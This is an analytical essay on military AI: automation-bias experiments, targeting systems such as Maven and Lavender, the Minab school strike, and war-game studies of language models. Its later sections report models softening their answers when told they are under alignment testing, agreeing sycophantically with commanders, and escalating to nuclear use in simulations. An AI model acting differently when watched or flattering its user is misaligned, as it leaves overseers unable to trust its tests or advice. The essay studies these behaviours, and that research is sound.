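*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a military targeting decision-support system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or distrust of the software, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Many critics of military AI had expected blind acceptance. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

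This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. It is much weaker evidence on whether they catch its mistakes, because the published summaries break down approval rates by the source of a recommendation but not by whether it was right. A soldier who approves 60% of the software's nominations instead of 70% may be refusing the bad ones or refusing at random. The students in Skitka's study also underrated their aid, but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

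*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment that varied whether the machine was right. The researchers showed 81 trainee officers short films in which a stranger approached a friendly soldier and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to their decisions, even after the researchers blurred the footage for a second group.

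The trainees made many mistakes of their own. In one set of films, the statistical model's coefficients imply that they chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29% when it was a camera. So the labels, right or wrong, had little visible effect even though the trainees badly needed help. But only 27 trainees saw the blurred films, and an experiment that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

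Other simulations have had the opposite result. The Houston Herald reported on two experiments by Colin Holbrook of the University of California, Merced, in which 558 people took part in simulated drone operations and consistently trusted an AI's advice too much. One plausible reason for the difference is that the Australian trainees could mostly rely on their own eyes, while Holbrook designed the task to leave people unsure. The brigade's officer, looking at a warm blur under a tree, probably has more in common with Holbrook's participants.

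### Why rare errors slip through

Making the machine more reliable can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy was constantly high than with aids whose accuracy varied. Vigilance research also shows that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. For an officer reviewing nominations, the signals are the wrong nominations, which are rarer when the machine is more reliable.

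Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, shows how this can happen to an officer who is neither lazy nor gullible. Suppose that all the signs that a nomination is wrong add up to a score. Right nominations score 0 on average and wrong ones score $d'$, with a bell-shaped spread of 1 around each average. If there are $R$ right nominations for every $W$ wrong ones, the officer makes the fewest errors by refusing only those that score above

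$$\frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln(R/W)}{d'}$$

As the software improves, $R/W$ grows, and the officer should demand stronger evidence before refusing a nomination. The alert reviewer, who refused 80% of wrong nominations and 5% of right ones, has a $d'$ of about 2.5. An officer with the same $d'$ who followed the rule would catch about 90% of the original software's mistakes, when it made 180 right nominations and 190 wrong ones. The same officer would catch fewer than 40% of the better software's mistakes, when it makes 180 right nominations and four wrong ones.

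The better software is still much safer, because two or three wrong attacks get through instead of about 20. An officer who considered a wrong attack twelve times as bad as a missed target, a weighting the rule doesn't use, would refuse on weaker evidence and catch about three quarters of the better software's mistakes.

All this assumes that the officer checks every nomination properly. At ten seconds each, 184 nominations take half an hour to check, and the officer would catch at most four mistakes. An officer who also has a radio to answer and another screen to watch will be tempted to skip some checks, and on most days nothing bad will come of it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks. It also cites a reliability threshold of roughly 70 to 75%, below which people may do worse with an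 aid than without one. Maven's reported 60% is below that threshold, though the threshold comes from other tasks and may not apply to targeting.

In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, where people had less time or could see less of the aircraft, they switched to the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often. Some of this switching was sensible, because nobody could check the advice when a key feature was hidden. Fatigue seems to cause a different problem. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searching for undersea threats became more confident in their false alarms when they were tired. The cueing software did not improve their detection even when they were alert.

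This mechanism suggests that laboratory results may overstate how often people catch errors by good software. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed at 12 events in 100, the radiologists got wrong suggestions in 12 cases out of 40, and the aircraft advice was wrong about half the time. A system that errs once in 50 nominations would give its users much less reason to stay suspicious. Low stakes may bias the results in the other direction. The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total for taking part, and people might check more carefully if a mistake could kill a family.

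### What helps people catch more

A remedy is useful if it makes people accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting nearly as many right ones. Studies of several popular remedies have shown only that they change how much people trust the machine.

When the Israeli researchers gave participants more detailed information about a recommendation, the gap between the software and the human officers disappeared. They also report in their abstract that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. Explanations thus raised acceptance of the software's advice, which is an improvement only if the advice is good. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found two in which reliance did not change despite added explanations or better integration into the workflow. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which concluded that explanations that are too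 simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The designs that worked best got people to verify the output independently. This suggests giving the officer a button that opens last week's photograph of the field rather than a paragraph on why the software identified a tank.

Statements about a system's reliability have a similar weakness. West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. The adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right, so the label increased reliance without helping the cadets spot errors. Kahn and colleagues regard the increase as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were accurate. A confidence score for each target could work better if the system's mistakes did receive low scores.

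Asking people to decide before they see the advice is promising, but the evidence is indirect. Everyone in the aircraft experiments committed to an answer first, and relatively few then changed a right answer to a wrong one. The radiologists, who had the AI's suggestion as they rated each mammogram, made mistakes far more often. The tasks and the people were so different that the order of steps may explain little of this gap. Deciding first also takes time, and it can't prevent an omission error if the software chooses which pictures the officer sees.

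Skitka tested several simpler measures on 144 students, using the same flight task. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, some were told they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some were told this and also given an explanation of automation bias and the two errors it causes. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction from the aid.

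Only the explanation of the bias clearly worked. Students who received it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training and 3.31 among those ordered to verify. That is about a third fewer than after the usual training, but still more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The explanation had no effect on omission errors. The order to verify made no significant difference, and neither did the on-screen prompt or the second person, which resemble the warning box and second signature an army might add after a bad strike.

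Planting known errors in training addresses the problem that real ones are rare. In the vigilance experiments, people who had trained with frequent signals later detected more of them, even when signals had become rare. If the same holds for software errors, an officer who has spent a week catching planted tractors should be better at catching a real one a month later. Planted errors also let trainers give feedback, which in Mackworth's tests reduced the decline in detection. They would need to resemble the software's actual mistakes, because an officer who learns to spot crude fakes may be no better at judging a difficult blur.

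The evidence for regular practice without the machine is weaker. People who did well on unaided aircraft identification were less easily swayed by the machine afterwards, and the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. Neither finding shows that extra practice would have the same effect, because skilled people may differ in other ways. Still, an officer needs to be able to tell a tank from a tractor without the software to have any basis for overruling it.

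## What is left to decide when software proposes the targets?

So far the officer has judged one nomination at a time. By the time a nomination arrives, though, software and earlier human choices have settled which objects to show, in what order and with which weapon. In a modern targeting system, the work runs roughly like this:

1. Data fusion: software puts drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports on one map, and works out which of them describe the same object. People chose beforehand which databases to connect and how long to trust an old entry.
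2. Detection: image-recognition models score each object, and anything above a threshold gets a box and a label on the screen. An analyst decides whether the label is right. Objects below the threshold get no label, so the analyst may never look at them.
3. Nomination: an analyst, or software working through stored records, adds the object to a list of proposed targets, and the software ranks the list. A person decides which proposals to take forward, but the ranking influences which ones that person reads first.
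4. Matching to a weapon: software compares the aircraft, guns and missiles within reach and recommends a few. A person picks one. Whoever decided how much speed should count against fuel has already settled which option comes first.
5. Legal and collateral-damage review: planners estimate how many civilians the weapon would harm. A military lawyer advises whether the target is lawful and whether that harm would be excessive for the military gain. The estimate depends on what the records say the building is, and preset casualty limits can determine how senior the approving commander must be.
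6. Approval: a commander approves, refuses or asks for more information.

People make decisions throughout, but only about what the earlier steps let through. Suppose the brigade's 370 nominations arrive on a night when its guns can attack only 40 targets. The alert reviewer approves a little over half of what the software nominates, so they would reach 40 approvals after about 70 pictures, or sooner if the software ranks the nominations well, and nobody would look at the other 300.

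Fixed targets such as headquarters can skip the detection step because they often come from lists that analysts have built up over years. The decisive judgement may therefore be a label that someone entered long ago.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The US Maven Smart System brings most of these steps into one program. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to the armed forces, at first mainly to find objects in drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. In Pentagon demonstrations, a yellow box appears around a possible target. The user selects it, compares weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel,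 orders the strike and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has said that staff used to move the same information by hand between eight or nine systems.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, extrapolating from a claim by Palantir, the vendor, that the number doubles every six months.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000. An anonymous official credited image recognition with a tenfold increase in targeting speed, and language models with a further fivefold increase.

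All these figures measure output. CSIS also claims that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates. Maven's reported 60% accuracy is for recognising objects, which is only one part of a targeting decision. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran.

Software can recognise an object correctly and still contribute to a bad attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and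 never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but even a perfect vehicle detector would leave people to find out who was inside, and the raid left little time for that.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used two systems that raise the same problem at a larger scale. The Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender deals with people.

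The Gospel is the less disputed of the two because the military has described it publicly. In 2023 the military said that the system extracts intelligence automatically and recommends targets to a human analyst. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that year that the system had generated 100 targets a day during the 2021 Gaza war, and that the military had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

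Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an article in +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Commanders reportedly approved its widespread use after a check of several hundred names found it right about 90% of the time. The officers said reviewers then often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

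The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and the military's own restrictions.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database that cross-references intelligence can also produce scores, and the military's reply describes what analysts must do rather than how long they took. An analyst could be ordered to examine every name independently and still spend 20 seconds on each. The officers' account is more specific and comes from people who say they did the work, but outsiders can't check it without the system's records.

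If the officers are right, the check they describe could have caught very few mistakes. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, most of them presumably men. The officers also said that commanders could lower the score threshold when they wanted more targets. Whoever lowered it would have exposed thousands more people to attack without deciding about any of them individually.

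### Ten minutes or twenty seconds

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets a day and each one gets a ten-minute review from one person. The reviews would take about 167 hours, so seven people would have to be working around the clock, which means 21 people on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, the reviews would take under six hours, and one person could finish them in a single shift.

A large army can find 21 reviewers, and could even find the roughly 210 needed to spend 100 minutes on each target. So if reviews last 20 seconds, it is more likely because commanders want answers sooner, or don't think a longer review is worth the delay, than because the army is short of people.

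Specialists are harder to find. If two military lawyers are on duty at any time and one of them must review each target, they have under three minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day. Cutting staff also reduces the time available for each target. If everyone did nothing but review for eight hours a day, the 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps cell could give each of 1,000 targets just under ten minutes, while the Iraq cell's 2,000 people could have given each one 16 hours. Both cells had plenty of other work, so neither would have come near these figures. But the hundredfold difference shows how much checking a force can lose when it treats software as a substitute for staff.

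How the reviewer uses the time also matters. An officer with 10 minutes can open last month's satellite image and look up the address, but one with 20 seconds can do little more than glance at the label again, which offers little protection against automation bias.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that the US pace had by then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, found that even in the opening days of its 2023 bombing of Gaza, Israel appeared to have hit only about half as many targets as were hit in the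 first days in Iran.

In a speech reported in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley put the US total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages 342 a day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 57 hours of work a day, or about seven people on eight-hour shifts.

Klare (2026) wrote in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to officials, Maven helped identify the top-priority targets and choose the weapons. But the pace of strikes doesn't show how quickly people reviewed the targets. Former military leaders told Albergotti that Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers then look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can request a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of satellite images of the site. On this account, much of the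 checking for the first day's strikes could have happened months or years earlier, which spreads out the work but also gives the records time to go out of date.

The totals also don't show how often reviewers rejected a target. The Decoder cites reports that Maven, using Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS counts more than 1,000 targets that Maven helped to strike. These figures come from different accounts and may not count the same things, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't reliably give the number of rejections.

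### What is known about Minab

On the first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and a pharmacy next door. Airwars (2026) identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Some early reports put the total at 175 or more. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles. The open-source investigators Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica reported that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

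More than 120 days later, the US government had not formally accepted blame, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. By June, the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military.

The most detailed account of what went wrong comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) and Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, both summarise its findings. With the inquiry itself unpublished, the evidence divides as follows:

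| | Established | Alleged | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | The US used Maven to help select targets in this campaign | Maven recommended the school site for the first day, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much | Whether commanders would have attacked the site anyway |
| Old data | Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years | The main military database still listed the site as an IRGC facility, although some analysts had noticed the changes | Why nobody corrected the entry |
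| Human review | The Pentagon had cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm | Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, partly because of those cuts | Who approved the strike, what they looked at and for how long |

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target lists rather than AI. Bloomberg's sources later said Maven had played a part. Both accounts can be true if people left a wrong label in the database and Maven then proposed the site based on that label.

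The outdated data looks like the more basic cause. The database entry would have been wrong even without Maven, and a database entry was also wrong before the Belgrade embassy bombing. If the entry had been correct, the school should never have reached the target list. Military experts told Albergotti that Central Command would have removed the target if anyone had identified it as a school.

Maven may still have contributed to the error. Bloomberg's sources said that it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that would have left less time for somebody to notice the playground. They also said that some staff were more confident in a target when Maven recommended it. But if Maven only passed on the old label, its recommendation added no evidence about the site.

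Central Command declined to answer questions from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about whether AI had a role, citing the investigation. Amnesty International has asked that the investigation cover how AI may have been used to gather intelligence, choose the target and take precautions, and that the results be made public. As of late October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

### Approval and control

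On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Five weeks later, the retired US general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with the targeting at Minab but that a person had made the final call. This was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. He is probably right, since nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that software ordered the attack, but that doesn't resolve the witnesses' concern that human approval may not be enough.

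The two statements are consistent because a person can approve a strike without controlling its outcome, since control depends on what they could have done differently. Suppose the commander who approved the Minab strike saw a site labelled as an IRGC facility, a recommendation from Maven and no warning about civilians. That commander was free to refuse but had no reason to. To control the outcome, they would have needed a way to learn that the label was wrong, such as a recent image beside the old one or the date of the last check.

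They would also have needed some say over the earlier steps. A commander who can only accept or reject each nomination has less control than one who can also change the threshold, ask what the software left out, or hold back every target whose record nobody has checked in five years. Holding back those targets might have stopped the Minab strike even if nobody spotted the mistake that day.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that the Pentagon should redesign its whole process for choosing targets, because putting a human in the loop is not a solution in itself. Crootof notes that the Pentagon had begun this work, hiring about 166 people from 2022 to reduce civilian harm, but eliminated their positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. On this view, the human decisions that mattered most for Minab may have been about staffing, and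 an officer reviewing a nominated target could not have reversed them.

### The case for targeting software

Defenders of these systems argue that they reduce mistaken strikes by giving people better information and more time to use it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such tools existed, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software cut collection to half their time, they would have almost 17 times as long for analysis. They could then look at ten times as many targets and still think longer about each.

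The calculation assumes that the analysts keep their jobs. If a commander also cut the staff from 2,000 to 20, the total time spent on analysis would fall to about a sixth of what it had been, even if the number of targets did not increase.

Evidence from earlier wars gives some support to the hope of fewer mistakes. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. Better identification could in principle prevent many of those. The same research found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell, so taking care did not seem to make them less effective.

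The school at Minab turned up in a scan of Iranian business listings, Albergotti notes, and a program could run such a search for every target on a list overnight. After the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Verification seems the most promising use of AI in targeting, because a program that searches for reasons not to strike can find evidence that the database lacks. If it raises a false alarm, the usual result is a delay.

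Stanley also hopes that people and machines will catch each other's mistakes, but at Minab both seem to have relied on the same record.

### What would settle it

"Fewer mistaken strikes" can mean a lower error rate or a smaller number of errors. If a force carries out 100 strikes and 4% hit the wrong target, it makes four mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets the force carry out 1,000 strikes, it makes 20. A defender of the software could reply that the extra strikes shorten the war and save lives overall, but that is a separate claim and much harder to test.

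There is little public evidence on the error rate. According to Airwars, the US military first publicly linked particular strikes to Maven in 2024, when Central Command's chief technology officer said its algorithms had helped find targets in Iraq and Syria. Reports said the strikes killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. The number of strikes Maven has aided remains classified. Shabibi analysed US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. But the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there earlier that year, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the software's effect.

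A fair test would need records that Maven's operators could probably collect already: the age of the data behind each nomination, the software's score and rank, how long each reviewer had the file open, which other sources they consulted, and whether they rejected the nomination. Investigators would then have to establish what was actually at each site, including some that reviewers rejected, since otherwise nobody would know how many real targets the reviews had excluded.

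The Pentagon could also test targeting cells with and without Maven on the same set of old cases, with some outdated records planted among them. Each cell would have equal staff and time. Comparing their wrong approvals and wrong refusals would show whether the software improves decisions or only speeds them up.

The records should include what the system displayed as well as what people decided, as the dispute over the USS Vincennes shows. Kahn and colleagues describe a crew overruling a correct identification, while Crootof writes that the system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and that the crew deferred to it. The same incident therefore serves as a warning against both too little trust in machines and too much.

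The United States has carried out enough strikes for a proper comparison. It takes about 1,100 strikes in each group to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4% with reasonable confidence, and the United States hit 13,000 targets in Iran in under six weeks. Few of those strikes may have been carried out entirely without Maven, but the Pentagon could still compare targets that had up-to-date records with those that had outdated ones, or targets reviewed for ten minutes with those reviewed for one.

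## How far can language models be trusted as military advisers?

Military headquarters now use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce parts of their plans. The models summarise reports, draft orders, and propose and compare courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. Some work as agents, which can use software tools and carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. An agent might search a database, open the files it finds, calculate driving times and write up three options.

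GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). It began with Google's Gemini, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of two competitors in August. Having an account doesn't mean someone's work has changed much. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) said in September that nobody at the Pentagon would notice a revolution in office work.

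Agent Network is more ambitious. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, included it in its January AI strategy to develop agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". At the June launch, the department described agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It said that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, which would make it a decision-support system. There is little public evidence on whether such tools produce better plans. In its advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI, which sells planning agents, promises only to save time.

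### Why a plan is harder to check than a target

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river by dawn. Overnight, a model reads 400 reports and gives the operations officer a two-page summary with three options: take the northern bridge, use a ford to the south, or wait a day. The model recommends the bridge.

An officer checking whether a shape under the trees is a tank or a tractor has a fact to find out. There may be no such fact about the best way across a river. If the bridge is faster but the ford is safer, two good officers could disagree about which matters more. The result won't settle their disagreement, because luck can make a poor plan succeed or a good one fail.

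The model also selected what the officer read. If one of the 400 reports came from an engineer patrol that thought the bridge too weak for tanks, and the two-page summary left it out, the officer could not tell from the summary that anything was missing. Reading every report at two minutes each would take over 13 hours, and reading 40 at random would give the officer a one in ten chance of finding that report. Three reasonable options also look like a complete set, so the officer might never think of a fourth, such as borrowing bridging equipment from another unit.

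Agents add another difficulty, because each step builds on the last. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, it completes a 20-step task without error 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. An agent that gets the bridge's weight limit wrong in its third step may use that figure to write a march timetable in its twelfth, and the timetable will be consistent with the wrong limit.

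### From the first war games to simulated nuclear crises

Questions of strategy rarely have a right answer, so researchers have mostly studied what models choose in simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an early example by Rivera and colleagues (2024). Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for invented nations while another model worked out the consequences. All five showed significant escalation at first. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most of them occasionally used violence or nuclear weapons. A 2025 study found similar results in 12 later models.

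Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and human national-security experts the same US–China crisis scenario. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed greatly when the scenario was altered. Those models are long out of date, but the study is still valuable because most later ones don't compare models with people.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

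In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini deliberately chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the game's random accidents escalated a lesser action. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 changed most under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suggests that its training had taught it restraint that pressure could overcome. This should worry the brigade's staff, because a model that seemed cautious in a relaxed trial might behave differently hours before a dawn crossing. The evidence is thin, though, because each model played only a handful of games of each kind, and the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which could explain part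 of the change.

The rules also make the lack of concessions less surprising. On each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, and a side that gained enough territory won. A game could end in victory, surrender or mutual destruction, or when the turns ran out, but not in a negotiated settlement. A model that made a concession was therefore likely to lose territory and get nothing in return.

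*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with separate questions instead of a game. The researchers, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries as the decision-makers. Each model answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

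The eight models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness. A less random setting would probably give more consistent answers, but not necessarily better ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

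### What a simulated game can show

In Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, the models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 took part in this test as well as in Payne's and Jensen's, so its results can be compared:

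| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis of many turns | 64% of its games |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move, where launching guarantees victory | 93–100% of runs |

Some of this spread arises because a game with many turns offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in the rules and the prompt. None of these numbers show how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike in a real headquarters, and they are even less useful for judging advice on the brigade's river crossings.

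*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that a simulation's level of abstraction can affect how much moral judgement it involves. A model moving pieces for an imaginary resource called "oranium", as in Touchent's game, may treat the decision as a puzzle with lower moral stakes. Jensen and colleagues add that a model in service, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the one they tested. None of these three studies had an officer read the advice and decide what to do with it.

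Comparisons within one test are more informative. If a model's recommendation changes while the facts stay the same, the cause must be either chance or whatever the researcher altered, and neither is a good reason for a brigade to cross at the bridge instead of the ford. These games are probably most useful for finding such changes.

### Wording, agreement and invented facts

Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's advice. In Touchent's game, when the country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Five other models recommended launching in most runs regardless of language, so consistency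 across languages does not show that a model's advice is sound.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The scenarios varied whether the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost were high or low. In half of the 12,800 trials, Chupilkin added one sentence at the start of the prompt to tell the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and the average fell for every model.

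The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the models' answers. Without it, that factor was the chance of success for 17 models. With it, the factor was civilian casualties for 12. Chupilkin stresses that this doesn't prove deception. It is still a serious problem for anyone buying such a model, because a model may give gentler advice in an announced safety test than it later gives officers. Chupilkin recommends comparing open tests with less obvious ones.

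A different failure is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's view. If the brigade commander writes "I'm inclined to take the bridge, compare the options", the model may favour the bridge in its comparison. Chupilkin cites earlier research showing that models adjust their answers to what users believe, but the 2026 war games did not measure this. A staff could test for it by submitting the same reports twice, once saying that the commander leans towards the bridge and once towards the ford. If the recommendation changes to match the stated preference, it adds nothing to what the commander already thought.

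The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, has argued that AI agents could reduce groupthink and favour-seeking among staff officers, which is one of the main arguments for using them in planning. This is plausible because a model has no career to advance. But a sycophantic model would also agree too readily with the commander, and if every section of the staff used the same model, they could all make the same mistake.

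Models also invent facts, such as a report that nobody wrote or a weight limit that appears in no document. The war games did not measure this either, because they scored choices rather than factual claims. Invented facts are easier to catch than omissions. If the software links every statement to its source, the officer can open the engineers' report and look for the weight limit. But the links will not lead to a report that the summary left out, so somebody would have to search the original reports for reasons not to use the bridge.

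Asking the model why it prefers the bridge is a weaker check. According to research that Chupilkin cites, a model's explanation can leave out the cue that changed its answer.

### Putting the person above the cycle

Annett and Giordano (2026), who work at the US National Defense University but write in a personal capacity, describe in *Losing the Loop* how an officer can gradually lose influence over decisions that are still formally theirs. As with targeting software, the officer ends up choosing from a list that the software has already ranked and narrowed, and questions the software less as it keeps performing well. Reports on the results come back through the same data systems, so the software may seem to have been right because nobody has checked what happened on the ground.

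In the second part of their essay, Annett and Giordano call passive monitoring insufficient and propose a remedy called SYNTHComm (Synthesized Command and Control). Commanders would adjust the machine's autonomy according to the risk, and a person would have to approve any step past a set escalation threshold. The system's outputs would be transparent, and a log would record each decision.

In August 2026, Annett and Giordano went further in two essays with John Murray about cognitive warfare, the contest over what people believe and how they decide. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* argues that events now move faster than the observe, orient, decide, act cycle, so a situation has changed by the time a staff has studied it and acted. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* therefore proposes to have a person supervise the cycle. Machines would observe, orient and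 act at their own speed, within limits that the person sets and can adjust. The person would return to direct control to make the decision itself.

The August proposal is hard to reconcile with the April warning. Annett and Giordano had seen much of the danger in the orient step, where software ranks and frames information, and the later proposal gives machines that step, among others. The brigade's officer would still choose between the bridge and the ford, but would know even less about what was in the 400 reports. Setting limits in advance would help only if the officer had foreseen what the software might get wrong.

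The proposal also does not remove the delay. If the software updates its picture every minute and the officer needs 20 minutes to decide, the picture will change 20 times before the decision. The officer can decide on old information or approve a recommendation almost at once, but approving that quickly gives up most of the judgement the proposal is meant to protect.

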